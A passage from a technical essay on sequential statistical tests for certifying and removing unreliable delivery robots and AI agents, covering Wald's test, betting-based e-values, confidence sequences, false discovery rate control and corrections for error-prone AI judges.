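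Textbooks usually set the thresholds slightly closer together, at ln((1 − β)/α) and ln(β/(1 − α)). These guarantee only that the two risks add up to at most α + β, so one of them can slightly exceed its own limit, although Maghsoodloo's *Binomial and Sequential Testing* describes them as keeping each risk within its limit. In the running example, they would allow certification after 54 straight passes. The wider thresholds require two more passes but keep each risk within its own limit.

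### How long a verdict takes

The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity, as it did for removal. If r is the chance that the test ends in removal and c the chance that it ends in certification, then, ignoring overshoot,

E[T] ≈ [r ln(1/α) − c ln(1/β)] / d(p),

where d(p) is the average change in the score per trial. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.05, d(p) is −0.0167. If removal were impossible, the score would take 2.996/0.0167, or about 180 trials, to reach the lower threshold. But the test removes some of these robots first, which brings the average down to 149, or about 155 after allowing for overshoot.

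The same calculation for other robots gives these approximate figures:

| Failure rate | Chance of certification | Average trials to a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99% | 77 |
| 0.05 | 92% | 155 |
| 0.07 | 52% | 205 |
| 0.10 | 4 to 5% | 110 |
| 0.20 | almost none | 24 to 31 |

A zero-failure demonstration certifies a robot after 29 straight passes, much sooner than the sequential test, with the same 5 percent risk of certifying a robot whose failure rate is 0.10. However, a robot with a failure rate of 0.05 has only a 23 percent chance of passing 29 times in a row, compared with a 92 percent chance of certification in the sequential test, which uses more trials and allows occasional failures.

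A fairer comparison is with a fixed-size test that has the same two risks. It would give every robot 240 trials and certify those with at most 16 failures. The sequential test needs about a third fewer trials for a robot with a failure rate of 0.05 and less than half as many for one with a failure rate of 0.10.

In the fleet of 1,000, the sequential test would certify about 360 robots, including nearly all of the 250 protected ones, about 110 gap robots and two or three unsafe ones. The one-sided test would eventually leave only about 320 in service, because it keeps testing the gap robots until it has removed most of them.

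The operator also has to decide whether a certified robot can still be removed. If the removal rule keeps running, it will eventually remove the two or three unsafe robots, but also about 40 gap robots that meet the requirement. That loss is probably worth accepting when a failure can injure someone. Scoring the deliveries costs little, and a certificate covers only the record up to the day it was issued. The certificate also has to expire when the robot changes.

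### Robots near the requirement

The two-sided test runs longest for robots with failure rates near 0.07, where the score has almost no trend. The test always reaches a verdict eventually. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026), which applies Wald's test to systems with random outputs, limits the chance of a wrong verdict only for failure rates outside the gap between the two rates. A robot at 0.07 is about equally likely to get either verdict, and both are tolerable for a robot whose failure rate is in the gap.

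Some tests also run much longer than the average of 205 trials. If the operator stops every test at 300 deliveries, roughly one in five robots at 0.07 and about one in ten at 0.05 will still be undecided.

Recording these robots as undecided preserves both guarantees, because a cap only takes away chances to cross a threshold. Forcing a verdict at the cap would not preserve them. If the operator certified every robot that reached the cap, the chance of certifying one at exactly 0.10 would rise from under 5 percent to 7 or 8 percent. If the operator removed them all, it would lose about a tenth of the robots at 0.05, in addition to those the test already removes. An undecided robot can stay on quiet routes while its record grows, if the harm budget allows it.

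A cap also makes Wald's thresholds less suitable. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example of testing whether the average of 100 measurements is 0 or 0.3. When it is 0.3, a conventional test at the end detects this 91 percent of the time. A sequential test based on the likelihood ratio detects it by then only 79 percent of the time, because it reserves some of its error allowance for measurements after the 100th, which are never taken.

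Koning and van Meer show how to recover the lost power when the maximum number of trials is known in advance. The tester starts from the fixed-size test and, after each observation, calculates the probability that it will end in a rejection if the hypothesis under test is true. In the 240-trial plan above, the hypothesis is that the robot's failure rate is 0.10, and rejecting it means certifying the robot. The operator therefore tracks the chance that a robot with this record and a failure rate of 0.10 would finish with at most 16 failures. The result after 240 trials is the same as in the fixed-size test, so looking early does not reduce power.

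The fixed-size design with early looks is slower than Wald's test. Its verdict is certain only when the remaining trials cannot change it, which for a flawless robot happens at trial 224. Koning and van Meer describe an older variant that stops once the probability passes a chosen level, which allows a larger error. Stopping at 90 percent raises the limit on false certification from 0.05 to 0.05/0.9, or 0.056, and a flawless robot then needs about 120 passes. Wald's test certifies it after 56. An operator with a hard limit on trials may prefer the fixed-size design, but one whose working fleet produces trials every day has little reason to give up the speed.

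### Betting that a robot is safe

Many recent methods describe the evidence as the winnings of a gambler. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, define an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. If it also behaves like the gambler's fortune from trial to trial, the chance that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The inverted likelihood ratio above is one example. (Sadhuka and colleagues use the idea to stop an agent partway through a task that looks likely to fail, so they judge a single run rather than a failure rate.)

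*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses such bets to certify AI agents. In terms of failure rates, the hypothesis is that the unit fails each trial with probability at least µ, whatever happened before. The operator starts with one dollar and chooses a bet size λ before each trial. A pass multiplies the money by 1 + λµ, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ(1 − µ). The operator breaks even on average if the failure rate is µ and loses money on average if it is higher. The operator certifies the unit when the money reaches 1/β dollars.

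With µ at 0.10, a bet of 0.556 multiplies the money by 1.056 after a pass and by 0.5 after a failure. These multipliers are exactly those of Wald's test for 0.05 against 0.10, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that they match for any pair of rates. The operator may use any other bet below 1.11, and may change it as the record grows, without raising the risk of a false certificate. A poor choice only makes certification slower or less likely. For a robot with a failure rate of 0.05, halving the bet raises the average number of trials to certification from about 180 to about 260, if removal is left out. With a bet of 1.0, each failure takes away 90 percent of the money, and the same robot has only about a 53 percent chance of ever earning a certificate.

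An operator who does not know which bet suits a robot can run several at once. The guarantee still holds if the operator splits the dollar equally among four bets and adds up the results. The total is always at least a quarter of what the best bet would have earned with the whole dollar.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their software on 8,000 simulated agents that sat exactly at the limit, each with 500 trials and a tolerance of 5 percent. Across six bet sizes, at most 4.71 percent of the agents ever received a certificate. The paper also reports average times to certification, from 14.6 trials with the largest bet to 403.9 with the smallest, to show how much a poor bet size delays certification. But these times come from the same simulated agents, none of which deserved a certificate, so they show when false certificates tend to appear and are of little use for estimating how fast a good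 agent earns one.

A certificate in this system is permanent. The developers fed 340 consecutive failures to an agent that had already qualified, and its certificate stayed in force. This is mathematically correct, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the betting wealth ever reaches the threshold. But the permanence is a strong reason for operators to keep running the removal rule on certified units.

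### An upper limit that is always valid

A certificate shows only whether the failure rate is below µ. A confidence sequence gives a range for the failure rate after every trial, and with a chosen probability all of these ranges contain the true rate. The operator can therefore check the range at any time and stop testing for any reason.

An ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Rechecking it after every delivery eventually leads to a wrong answer, just as repeating a significance test does. An operator who approves a robot once the limit falls to 0.10 will eventually approve every robot whose true failure rate is exactly 0.10.

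One way to build a confidence sequence is to test every possible failure rate at once. The test statistic for a candidate rate q is the average probability of the robot's record across all failure rates from 0 to 1, divided by the record's probability at q. This ratio is a weighted average of likelihood ratios, so if q is the true rate, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

For k failures in n trials, the average has a simple form, and the quotient becomes

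W(q) = 1 / [(n + 1) × P(k failures in n trials at rate q)].

The operator rules out q when W(q) is at least 1/β, which is 20 when β = 0.05. This happens when the binomial probability of the count, which a spreadsheet can calculate, is at most β/(n + 1). The upper limit is the highest rate that the operator cannot rule out.

Here are the limits for a robot that steadily fails three deliveries in a hundred, with β at 0.05:

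| Trials | Failures | Limit valid at any time | Limit valid only at a preset time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.130 | 0.076 |
| 300 | 9 | 0.081 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 0.055 | 0.041 |

Being able to look at any time raises the limit, though the difference shrinks as the record grows. This robot's limit reaches 0.10 after about 180 deliveries, while Wald's test would certify it after about 95. A flawless robot needs 69 passes instead of 56. Wald's test is faster because it compares only one pair of rates. The confidence sequence is more useful to an operator who may later change the requirement, or who wants to send robots with a limit of 0.06 to one district and those with 0.10 to another.

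### Savings reported for AI agents

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing tool, gives each agent one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. The simplest version runs a fixed number of trials and computes an ordinary confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval meets the requirement and fails if the whole interval misses it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the highest acceptable failure rate is 15 percent and the agent fails 10 percent of its trials. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 trials, and the agent passes after 200.

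The example could mislead a tester because the stated error rate applies only when the number of trials is chosen beforehand. Someone who checks the results after 50, 100 and 200 trials and stops at the first clear verdict has three chances to pass a bad agent. A confidence sequence or the tool's sequential version, which uses Wald's test, would avoid this problem.

Bhardwaj's example of the sequential test uses a failure rate of 0.10 for a good agent and 0.20 for a bad one, with a 5 percent risk of rejecting a good agent and a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad one. The paper reports that a fixed-size test needs 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 for a good agent and 34 for a bad one. But the paper's own formula gives about 54 for a bad agent, so the sequential test saves about half the trials in both cases, not the 69 percent reported for bad agents.

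The reported saving is larger in the tool's experiments, which used an average of 22 trials instead of a fixed 100. They covered four language models and three kinds of task, but every agent passed every trial, so the number of trials never varied. The 78 percent saving therefore applies to an agent that never fails, compared with a batch of 100. Testing an agent that sometimes fails would save fewer trials, and testing one whose pass rate is near the requirement might save none.

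In another example, from Bhardwaj and colleagues, a sequential test needs roughly 58 sessions to distinguish a failure rate of 0.15 from one of 0.05 with a 5 percent risk of a false certificate. A fixed-size test of the same two rates needs about 75 to 90 sessions, depending on how often it should certify a good agent, so the sequential test saves between a quarter and a third. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the 58 sessions with a fixed sample of 184, but that is the number needed to estimate a failure rate to within 0.10 either way, using a formula that is cautious because it holds for any rate.

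*agent-risk* (2026) covers how to certify an agent after it has been changed, and gives both error rates. If every episode has at least the limiting probability of harm, its live test certifies the agent with probability at most α, which here is the risk of a false certificate. If the true probability of harm equals a chosen value below the limit, the test certifies the agent with probability at least 1 − β′. The thresholds are ln(1/α) and ln(1/β′), the same form as in the running example.

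### Savings reported for robots

Robot trials are expensive, and many laboratories run only 10 to 60 per policy, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Success*. The expense is a reason to stop testing early, but doing so without a correction inflates the rate of false positives, warns *AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies. The paper also notes that robotics papers usually rely on statistics that are accurate only for large samples.

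Snyder and colleagues compare two policies by betting that the new one is better. After each pair of trials, they multiply the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ is a bet between 0 and 1. They declare the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/α. If the trials run out first, the test ends without a decision.

A replay of records from an earlier study compared sequential tests with full batches of 2,000 simulated runs and 500 real ones. The study covered five simulated tasks and five on real robots. When each run was scored only as a success or failure, sequential tests saved 25 to 35 percent of the simulated runs and 16 to 25 percent of the real ones. Scoring partial progress raised the savings to about 70 percent in simulation and about 45 percent on real robots.

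These savings are measured against the number of runs in the earlier study, a number that Snyder and colleagues call arbitrary for the real robots. A larger batch would have made the savings look larger. The savings also come from a few easy comparisons. Using success or failure alone, their method reached a decision on only two of the five real tasks, after 25 and 19 runs per policy. On the other three, it used all 50 runs without reaching a decision.

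Comparing two policies also doesn't show that either is safe. If one fails 30 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, the test will correctly rank the first higher, but both exceed a 10 percent limit on failures. Partial credit has a similar drawback, since a robot that completes 90 percent of a delivery and then strikes someone would get a high score.

In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) construct a confidence sequence for a single policy's average performance on real robots. This average is a success rate if each run scores 0 or 1. They combine real runs with simulator estimates to reduce the number of real runs needed. Their demonstrations use synthetic data, so it is still unknown how many runs the method would save on a real fleet. A simulator is less useful for delivery robots that already produce thousands of scored trials than for a laboratory limited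 to 50 runs.

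## Sharing trials among many units and counting errors across the fleet

The operator applies the removal and certification rules to one robot's record at a time. With 1,000 robots, the operator also has to decide which robot makes the next delivery and how many mistakes are acceptable across the fleet. A small chance of error per robot can add up to dozens of errors among a thousand.

### Every remaining unit needs trials

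The proof that the operator eventually removes every unsafe unit assumes that each unit keeps getting trials. Dispatch software that favors reliable robots can break this assumption. Suppose the software gives every robot one delivery and then always picks the robot with the lowest share of failed deliveries. About 100 robots fail their first delivery, and roughly 75 of those are unsafe. These 100 robots have failed every delivery, while every other robot has at least one pass, so the software never picks any of the 100 again. Their evidence scores stay at 0.693, below the removal threshold of 2.303, and the 75 unsafe robots remain on the list permanently.

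An idle robot harms nobody, and the bound on exposure holds whatever order the robots are tested in. But a robot's place on the list is then no evidence that it is safe, and the 75 robots return to service on busy days, when every robot has to work.

To rule this out, Castellano and colleagues require a λ-soft strategy, in which each of the n remaining units has a chance of at least λ/n of being tested next, for some fixed λ above 0 and at most 1. Picking at random with equal chances gives λ = 1. An operator who wants to favor the best robots can let the software assign nine deliveries in ten and give the tenth to a robot drawn at random from all those left, which makes λ equal to 0.1. Strict rotation does not meet the definition, because only one unit can be next at any moment. The proof still holds for it, though, because it requires only that every unit get endless trials.

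### How long it takes to clear the fleet

Let T be the number of trials, over the whole fleet, until the last unsafe unit is gone. Castellano and colleagues bound its average using the exposure. Each of the M unsafe units gets at most B trials on average, where B is 145 in the running example after the correction for overshoot. As long as one unsafe unit remains among the K − M safe ones, the next trial goes to an unsafe unit with probability at least λ/(K − M + 1). The average exposure is therefore at least that fraction of the average T, which gives

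E[T] ≤ M(K − M + 1)B / λ.

With 500 unsafe robots among 1,000 and equal chances, the bound is 500 × 501 × 145, or about 36 million deliveries. The fleet makes 3 million a year, so this is about twelve years of deliveries.

The bound is correct but very loose, because the proof assumes the worst case throughout, with only one unsafe robot among 500 safe ones. At the start, however, half of all deliveries go to unsafe robots.

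The per-unit deadline gives a much better figure. If the operator tests every remaining robot once per round, an unsafe robot survives t rounds with probability at most r^t/√α, where r is 0.99537. For a 99 percent chance that all 500 unsafe robots are gone, it is enough to reduce each one's survival probability to 0.01/500, or 0.00002. That takes 2,581 rounds, about ten months of deliveries, and at most 2.6 million trials, though the total would be nearer 0.9 million because the operator removes most of the fleet along the way. One unsafe robot needed 1,242 rounds for the same confidence. Having 500 only doubles the deadline because each robot's chance of survival shrinks exponentially with each round.

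Random selection does about as well as rotation. Each trial reaches a given robot with probability at least λ/K, so the same argument shows that all M unsafe units are gone with probability 1 − δ after

K / (λ(1 − r)) × ln(M / (δ√α))

trials. For equal chances and 99 percent confidence, this is again about 2.6 million. If only one delivery in ten goes to a robot drawn at random, it is 26 million. The formula also implies an average of at most about 1.8 million trials under equal chances, a twentieth of the 2023 figure. The 2023 bound is tighter only when very few units are unsafe (up to five in 1,000) or nearly all of them are.

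Most of these trials go to safe robots, and some of that is unavoidable because the operator cannot know that no unsafe robot remains without testing the safe ones. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* for any procedure that finds every unsafe unit with probability 1 − δ while limiting the share of wrongful removals. When both error rates are small, the procedure must also run on the order of ln(1/δ)/kl(µ − ε, µ) trials on each safe unit. With δ at 0.01, that is roughly 276 deliveries for a robot with a failure rate of 0.05.

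### Sending trials to the undecided units

If the total number of trials is fixed in advance, dividing them equally among the robots seems wasteful, because borderline robots need far more trials than clear cases. The thresholding bandit problem is how to divide a fixed number of trials so that every unit is correctly classified as above or below a limit.

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, give a simple rule. After one trial of each unit, the next trial always goes to the unit with the smallest value of

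√n × (|observed failure rate − limit| + precision),

where n is the number of trials that unit has had. Mistakes about units closer to the limit than the precision do not count. To match the running example, the limit would be 0.075 and the precision 0.025, so that the ignored band runs from 0.05 to 0.10.

Suppose two robots have made 20 deliveries each, and one has failed 10 percent of them and the other 25 percent. Their values are 0.22 and 0.89, so the first robot gets the next trial. If its observed failure rate stays at 10 percent, the second robot won't get another trial until the first has had 320 in total.

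The guarantee depends on a measure of difficulty, H, which is the sum over all units of 1/(distance from the limit + precision)². For pass-fail trials, the chance of any mistake that counts is at most

exp(−T/(16H) + 2 ln((ln T + 1)K)).

Locatelli and colleagues also prove that, for large budgets, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than constant factors in the exponent, but those constants matter a great deal in practice. For the fleet of 1,000, H is about 317,000, and the formula guarantees a 5 percent chance of error only after 115 million trials. By a standard bound, an equal quota of about 2,100 trials per robot, or 2.1 million in all, achieves the same. The rule surely performs far better than its guarantee. In simulations with ten units and 500 trials, only methods given the difficulty beforehand outperformed it.

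Even so, the rule would help little in this fleet. If trials follow its target proportions, 63 percent go to gap robots, where mistakes do not count. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 0.05 or 0.10 gets only about a quarter more trials than under equal sharing. The advantage is larger when most units are easy to judge. If 900 robots fail 1 percent of their deliveries, 50 fail 10 percent and 50 fail 20 percent, each robot in the 10 percent group gets three times its equal share. Locatelli and colleagues note that equal sharing is already optimal when all units are equally difficult to judge.

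*Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the expected number of misjudged units. For a large fleet, this is closer to what matters to an operator than counting any mistake as complete failure, since misjudging one robot in 1,000 would be an excellent result.

A sequential test makes most of this machinery unnecessary, because testing of a unit stops once it has a verdict and the remaining trials go to undecided units. With the two-sided test from the previous section, reaching a verdict on all 1,000 robots takes about 92,000 deliveries on average, compared with 240,000 for a fixed quota with the same two risks. The order of testing doesn't affect that total, because the number of trials a robot needs doesn't depend on when it is tested.

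### Finding some good units quickly

The order of testing matters when the operator wants only some of the good units. Kano, Honda and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback*. Under their rule, the tester next tries the unit with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its observed pass rate plus √(ln t/(2n)), where t is the number of trials so far in the whole fleet and n is the number for that unit. The tester announces each unit as good as soon as a lower confidence limit on its pass rate reaches the required level.

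The number of trials needed to find g good units among K with error risk δ grows like g ln(1/δ) + (K − g) ln ln(1/δ). Methods that sort every unit need on the order of K ln(1/δ). Finding only the good units takes fewer trials because only the g units announced as good need full proof, and the others are tested just enough to show that they are less promising. Kano and colleagues also point out that their bound on the time to classify every unit is the same for all the testing orders they compare.

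Suppose the operator needs 50 certified robots. Under equal sharing, no robot earns a certificate before the 56th round, by which time the fleet has made up to 56,000 deliveries. The operator could instead test one robot at a time, set it aside at its first failure, and certify it after 56 straight passes. Each robot then takes 15 deliveries on average and has a 9 percent chance of being certified, so 50 certificates take about 8,600 deliveries. The limit on false certification still holds, because it applies to each robot's record whenever the trials take place.

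This shortcut leaves hundreds of robots with few trials, and many of those robots are unsafe. The operator has found good robots but has not cleared the fleet, and should not treat the robots set aside as screened.

### The chance of any wrongful removal

The false-removal tolerance of 0.10 applies to each protected robot separately, so the operator may wrongly remove up to a tenth of them on average. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that all had a failure rate of exactly 0.05, the operator would remove about 79.

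A stricter goal is to limit the chance of even one wrongful removal, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. This chance is at most the sum of the individual robots' chances of being wrongly removed, so an operator with 1,000 robots can keep it to 5 percent by setting α to 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This works even if the robots' results depend on one another.

For a single robot with a tolerance α of 5 percent, the bound on the average number of trials before removal is 179. Making α 1,000 times as strict, at 0.00005, raises the bound to 513, which is less than triple, because each tenfold cut in α adds only about 111 trials at this slack. Each doubling of the fleet adds about 34, so the bound for a fleet of a million would be 847.

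The increase is modest for one robot, but across this fleet it raises deliveries by unsafe robots from about 27,000, under the running tolerance of 0.10, to 105,000. The operator keeps about 30 more robots, nearly all of them gap units, which works out to roughly 2,500 extra deliveries by unsafe robots for each robot kept. A slack of 0.02 with a tolerance of 0.30, one of the pairs compared earlier, keeps more robots and allows fewer deliveries by unsafe ones.

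Family-wise control makes more sense for certificates, where one error puts an unsafe robot on a busy street. The operator sets β to 0.00005 to hold the chance of any false certificate among 1,000 robots to 5 percent. A flawless robot then needs 184 straight passes for a certificate instead of 56.

With short records, such strict control may leave every comparison inconclusive. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, examined 130 recorded runs of AI coding agents to learn when an operator should restart an agent rather than let it continue. They computed confidence intervals that hold for all comparisons at once, and none of the 103 comparisons with data was conclusive. One apparent gain of 2.29 percentage points from restarting came from a single failed attempt. They add that a different statistical method might have settled some of the comparisons.

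### How common unsafe units are

Between ignoring the number of robots and forbidding any error lies a third goal, limiting the share of removals that are wrong. The false discovery rate is the average of this share:

FDR = E[wrongful removals / all removals],

where the ratio counts as zero if the operator removes nothing. If there are no unsafe units at all, every removal is wrong, and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

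The share depends heavily on how many unsafe units there were to begin with. Take a simpler fleet of 1,000 in which bad robots have a failure rate of 0.20 and good ones 0.05. The operator uses the one-sided test with a tolerance of 0.10, and eventually removes all the bad robots and about 7.9 percent of the good ones:

| Bad robots in the fleet | Good robots removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
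|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 71 | 42% |
| 10 | 78 | 89% |
| 1 | 79 | 99% |

The test and the evidence against each removed robot are the same in every row. A removed robot is almost certainly bad in the first fleet but probably good in the third, because the third fleet's 990 good robots, each with a small chance of removal, produce far more removals than its ten bad ones. If an operator sent all 88 removed robots back to the manufacturer as defective, 78 of them would be good.

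The test is still useful in the third fleet, since it finds all ten bad robots and keeps 92 percent of the good ones. But the operator should treat a removal there as a reason to examine the robot further. The operator could retest the 88 removed robots in a yard, starting a new record for each and using the two-sided test so that every robot gets a verdict. A second round would reject nearly all of the ten bad robots and about six good ones. After a third round, about one rejection in twenty would be wrong.

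The share of bad robots also changes as screening proceeds. A fleet that starts like the first row resembles the last row after the operator has removed nearly all the bad robots, so late removals are more likely to be mistakes than early ones. New batches from a better factory have the same effect.

### Limiting the share of wrongful removals

The operator usually does not know how many units are unsafe, so the threshold has to adapt to the data. The likelihood ratio makes this possible because it is an e-value, so it averages at most 1 for a protected unit. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) introduced a procedure called e-BH. For a fleet of K units and a chosen limit q on the false discovery rate, it works as follows:

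1. Rank all K units by their likelihood ratios, from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th ratio is at least K/(qk).
3. Remove the first k units.

With 1,000 robots and q at 0.05, removing a single robot requires a ratio of 20,000, the same as under family-wise control. Fifteen straight failures would be just enough. If 500 robots qualify together, each needs a ratio of 40. In the four fleets above, the bad robots need ratios of about 40, 200, 2,000 and 20,000, which they reach after an average of at most 46, 63, 87 and 111 deliveries. The operator therefore requires more evidence when unsafe robots are rare, without having to know in advance that they are.

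The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the procedure removes k units, and a protected unit with ratio L is one of them. Then L is at least K/(qk), so this unit's contribution to the wrongful share, 1/k, is at most qL/K. For a protected unit that stays, the contribution is zero, which is also at most qL/K. Adding up over the K₀ protected units and taking averages, with each L averaging at most 1, gives

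FDR ≤ qK₀/K.

In the original fleet, a quarter of the robots are protected, so the bound is 1.25 percent. The robots' results may depend on one another in any way, as long as each ratio averages at most 1. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the operator may remove any group of S units whose ratios all exceed K/(Sq), even if it is not the largest such group. The operator may therefore be able to spare a robot for other reasons.

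The count excludes gap units, as the conservation ratio does. Under the running settings, about 26 percent of removed robots met the requirement, while well under 1 percent are protected robots. e-BH limits only the percentage of removed robots that are protected.

#### Repeating the check as results arrive

The operator can rerun e-BH after every delivery. A removed unit gets no more trials, so its ratio stays fixed, and Lin and colleagues prove that later results then cannot reverse a removal. The k units already removed still have ratios of at least K/(qk), so e-BH always selects at least k units.

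Because the operator decides when to act by looking at the whole fleet, each ratio has to remain a valid e-value given everything known about the other robots. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that this condition holds when the units' data are independent, but can fail when one unit's past results reveal something about another's future results. It also holds if each new set of results depends on the past only through recorded conditions, such as the route or the weather. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) states the same bound for tests that stop at different times, provided all the ratios are valid given the shared information.

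The older Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance that a safe unit would produce evidence at least as strong as what was observed. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/K. If past results influence which unit gets the next trial, the p-values become dependent. According to *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021), the tester must then run the procedure at a level of about q/ln(16/q) to keep the false discovery rate below q. For a limit of 5 percent, that means a level of 0.9 percent. The e-value version needs no such correction. It loses some power when the older procedure is also valid, but the loss can be small. In one simulation from the 2020 paper, e-BH made 73.2 correct discoveries on average and Benjamini-Hochberg made 75.3.

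#### Choosing the next unit and limiting errors together

Jamieson and Jain's *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control* (2018) combined adaptive testing with a limit on false discoveries. In simulations, its method needed substantially fewer trials than equal sharing did. Lin and colleagues' newer method works with any e-value. For each remaining unit, it adds random noise to the average evidence per trial, and the noise shrinks as the record grows. It then tests the unit with the highest total. Units with strong evidence against them get most of the trials, but the noise means rarely tested units can still be chosen.

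Lin and colleagues compared this randomized method with equal sharing and with a greedy rule that always tests the unit closest to rejection. In one experiment, they searched 500 streams of text from a language model for a hidden statistical watermark, which about a fifth of the streams carried. Greedy testing was ahead at first because it quickly found the obvious cases. The randomized method later overtook it, and was well ahead of equal sharing throughout.

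The benefit of concentrating trials on suspect robots depends on where the trials take place. In a test yard, it saves money because the operator pays for every trial, and a failure there hurts nobody. On the street, where each trial is a delivery, it sends the most suspect robots out on the most deliveries. This removes them sooner but does not reduce the number of trials they need, and the trials it saves on good robots would have been useful deliveries.

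#### Fleets that keep growing

All these procedures assume a fixed K. If new robots arrive every month, the operator may have to judge each one without knowing how many will follow. Chen and Arias-Castro (2020), in *On the power of some sequential multiple testing procedures*, analyze two rules for this situation. Both spread the total allowance q over an infinite sequence of smaller allowances. LOND multiplies the next allowance by one plus the number of rejections so far, while LORD returns to the start of the sequence after each rejection.

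With q at 0.05 and allowances of 0.05/(i(i + 1)), the 100th robot has an allowance of about 0.000005. Under LOND, 49 earlier removals raise this to 0.00025. Under LORD, a robot that arrives just after a removal gets 0.025. Both rules keep the false discovery rate below q if the p-values are independent. Chen and Arias-Castro prove that, in large samples where few units are bad, LORD can detect about as much as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses all the results at once.

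Both rules require a decision on each robot when its turn comes, but an open-ended test does not guarantee one by then. The operator can fix an acceptance period of, say, 300 deliveries and use the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio at the end of it as the p-value. A robot that passes would then join the fleet, where the removal rule still applies.

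## Checking that the records fit the test's assumptions

The limits on wrongful removals and false certificates hold only if the scorer marks each trial correctly, a robot's earlier results don't help predict its later ones, and its failure rate stays constant. Working fleets violate all of these assumptions to some extent. Some violations do little harm, but a modest rate of scoring errors can lead the operator to remove nearly half of the best robots.

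### How scoring errors distort a record

In a fleet that makes 3 million deliveries a year, people can check only a few of the results, so a sensor, a program or an AI model usually scores the deliveries. Suppose this scorer marks 5 percent of passes as failures and misses 10 percent of failures. A robot with a failure rate of 0.05 fails 5 deliveries in 100 on average. The scorer records 4.5 of those failures and also marks 4.75 of the 95 passes as failures. The record therefore shows an average of 9.25 failures per 100 deliveries, and more than half of them are false alarms.

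If the judge catches a share s of failures and raises false alarms on a share f of passes, a unit with a true failure rate p has a recorded rate of

q = sp + f(1 − p).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same classical relation to AI judges. In the example, the relation becomes q = 0.05 + 0.85p.

The good robot's recorded rate of 0.0925 is above the zero-drift failure rate of 0.0724, so the operator is certain to remove it eventually, after 153 to 199 deliveries on average. The false-removal tolerance of 0.10 no longer holds for it. The same is true of every robot with a true failure rate above 0.026, including about 118 of the 250 protected robots in the fleet of 1,000.

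Missed failures have the opposite effect. If a judge raises no false alarms but misses more than about 28 percent of failures, a robot with a true failure rate of 0.10 has a recorded rate below 0.0724, and the operator may never remove it.

### Correcting the test

An operator who knows the judge's error rates can convert both failure rates that the test compares. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a failure limit this way, using error rates estimated from a small set of results with known answers. The requirement of 0.10 becomes 0.135, and the protected rate of 0.05 becomes 0.0925. Each recorded failure then adds ln(0.135/0.0925), or 0.378, to the evidence score, and each recorded pass subtracts 0.048. The removal threshold stays at ln 10. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.05 again has at most a 10 percent chance of removal.

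The correction restores the guarantee, but each trial still provides less information than it would with error-free records. For a robot whose failure rate equals the requirement, the average evidence per trial falls by more than half, from 0.0207 to 0.0096. The bound on the average number of trials before removal rises from 145 to 281, and the quickest possible removal takes seven recorded failures in a row instead of four. The loss is far worse when failures are rare. With a requirement of one failure in 1,000 and a slack of half that, the same judge would cut the evidence per trial about a hundredfold, because false alarms would far outnumber real failures.

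To measure the judge's error rates, people have to rescore a random sample of trials, including some that the judge passed, because the rates cannot be determined from the record alone. If they checked only the recorded failures, they would find false alarms but not the failures that the judge missed.

Error rates estimated from small samples are very uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated a judge that decided whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7 to 9 percent. At 9 percent, an uncorrected test would eventually remove a robot that never fails. The study then applied its calibration to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the judge is equally accurate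 on all of them.

When the error rates are uncertain, the operator should keep the guarantee by using the highest plausible recorded failure rate for a protected robot and the lowest for an unsafe one. Suppose calibration with about 1,800 labeled passes and 140 labeled failures narrows the false alarm rate to between 4 and 6 percent and the miss rate to between 5 and 15 percent. A protected robot's recorded failure rate is then at most 0.1045, and an unsafe robot's is at least 0.121. This small gap raises the bound on the average number of trials from 281 to about 1,760, so paying people to label more results may cost less than running the extra trials.

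Another option is to choose an alarm threshold that caps the false-alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues set theirs using labeled runs that succeeded. They need at least 59 such runs to be 95 percent confident that the alarm goes off on at most 5 percent of successful runs. This method doesn't limit how many failed runs the alarm misses.

### AI judges in practice

Several recent papers solve the relation above for the true failure rate:

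p = (q − f) / (s − f).

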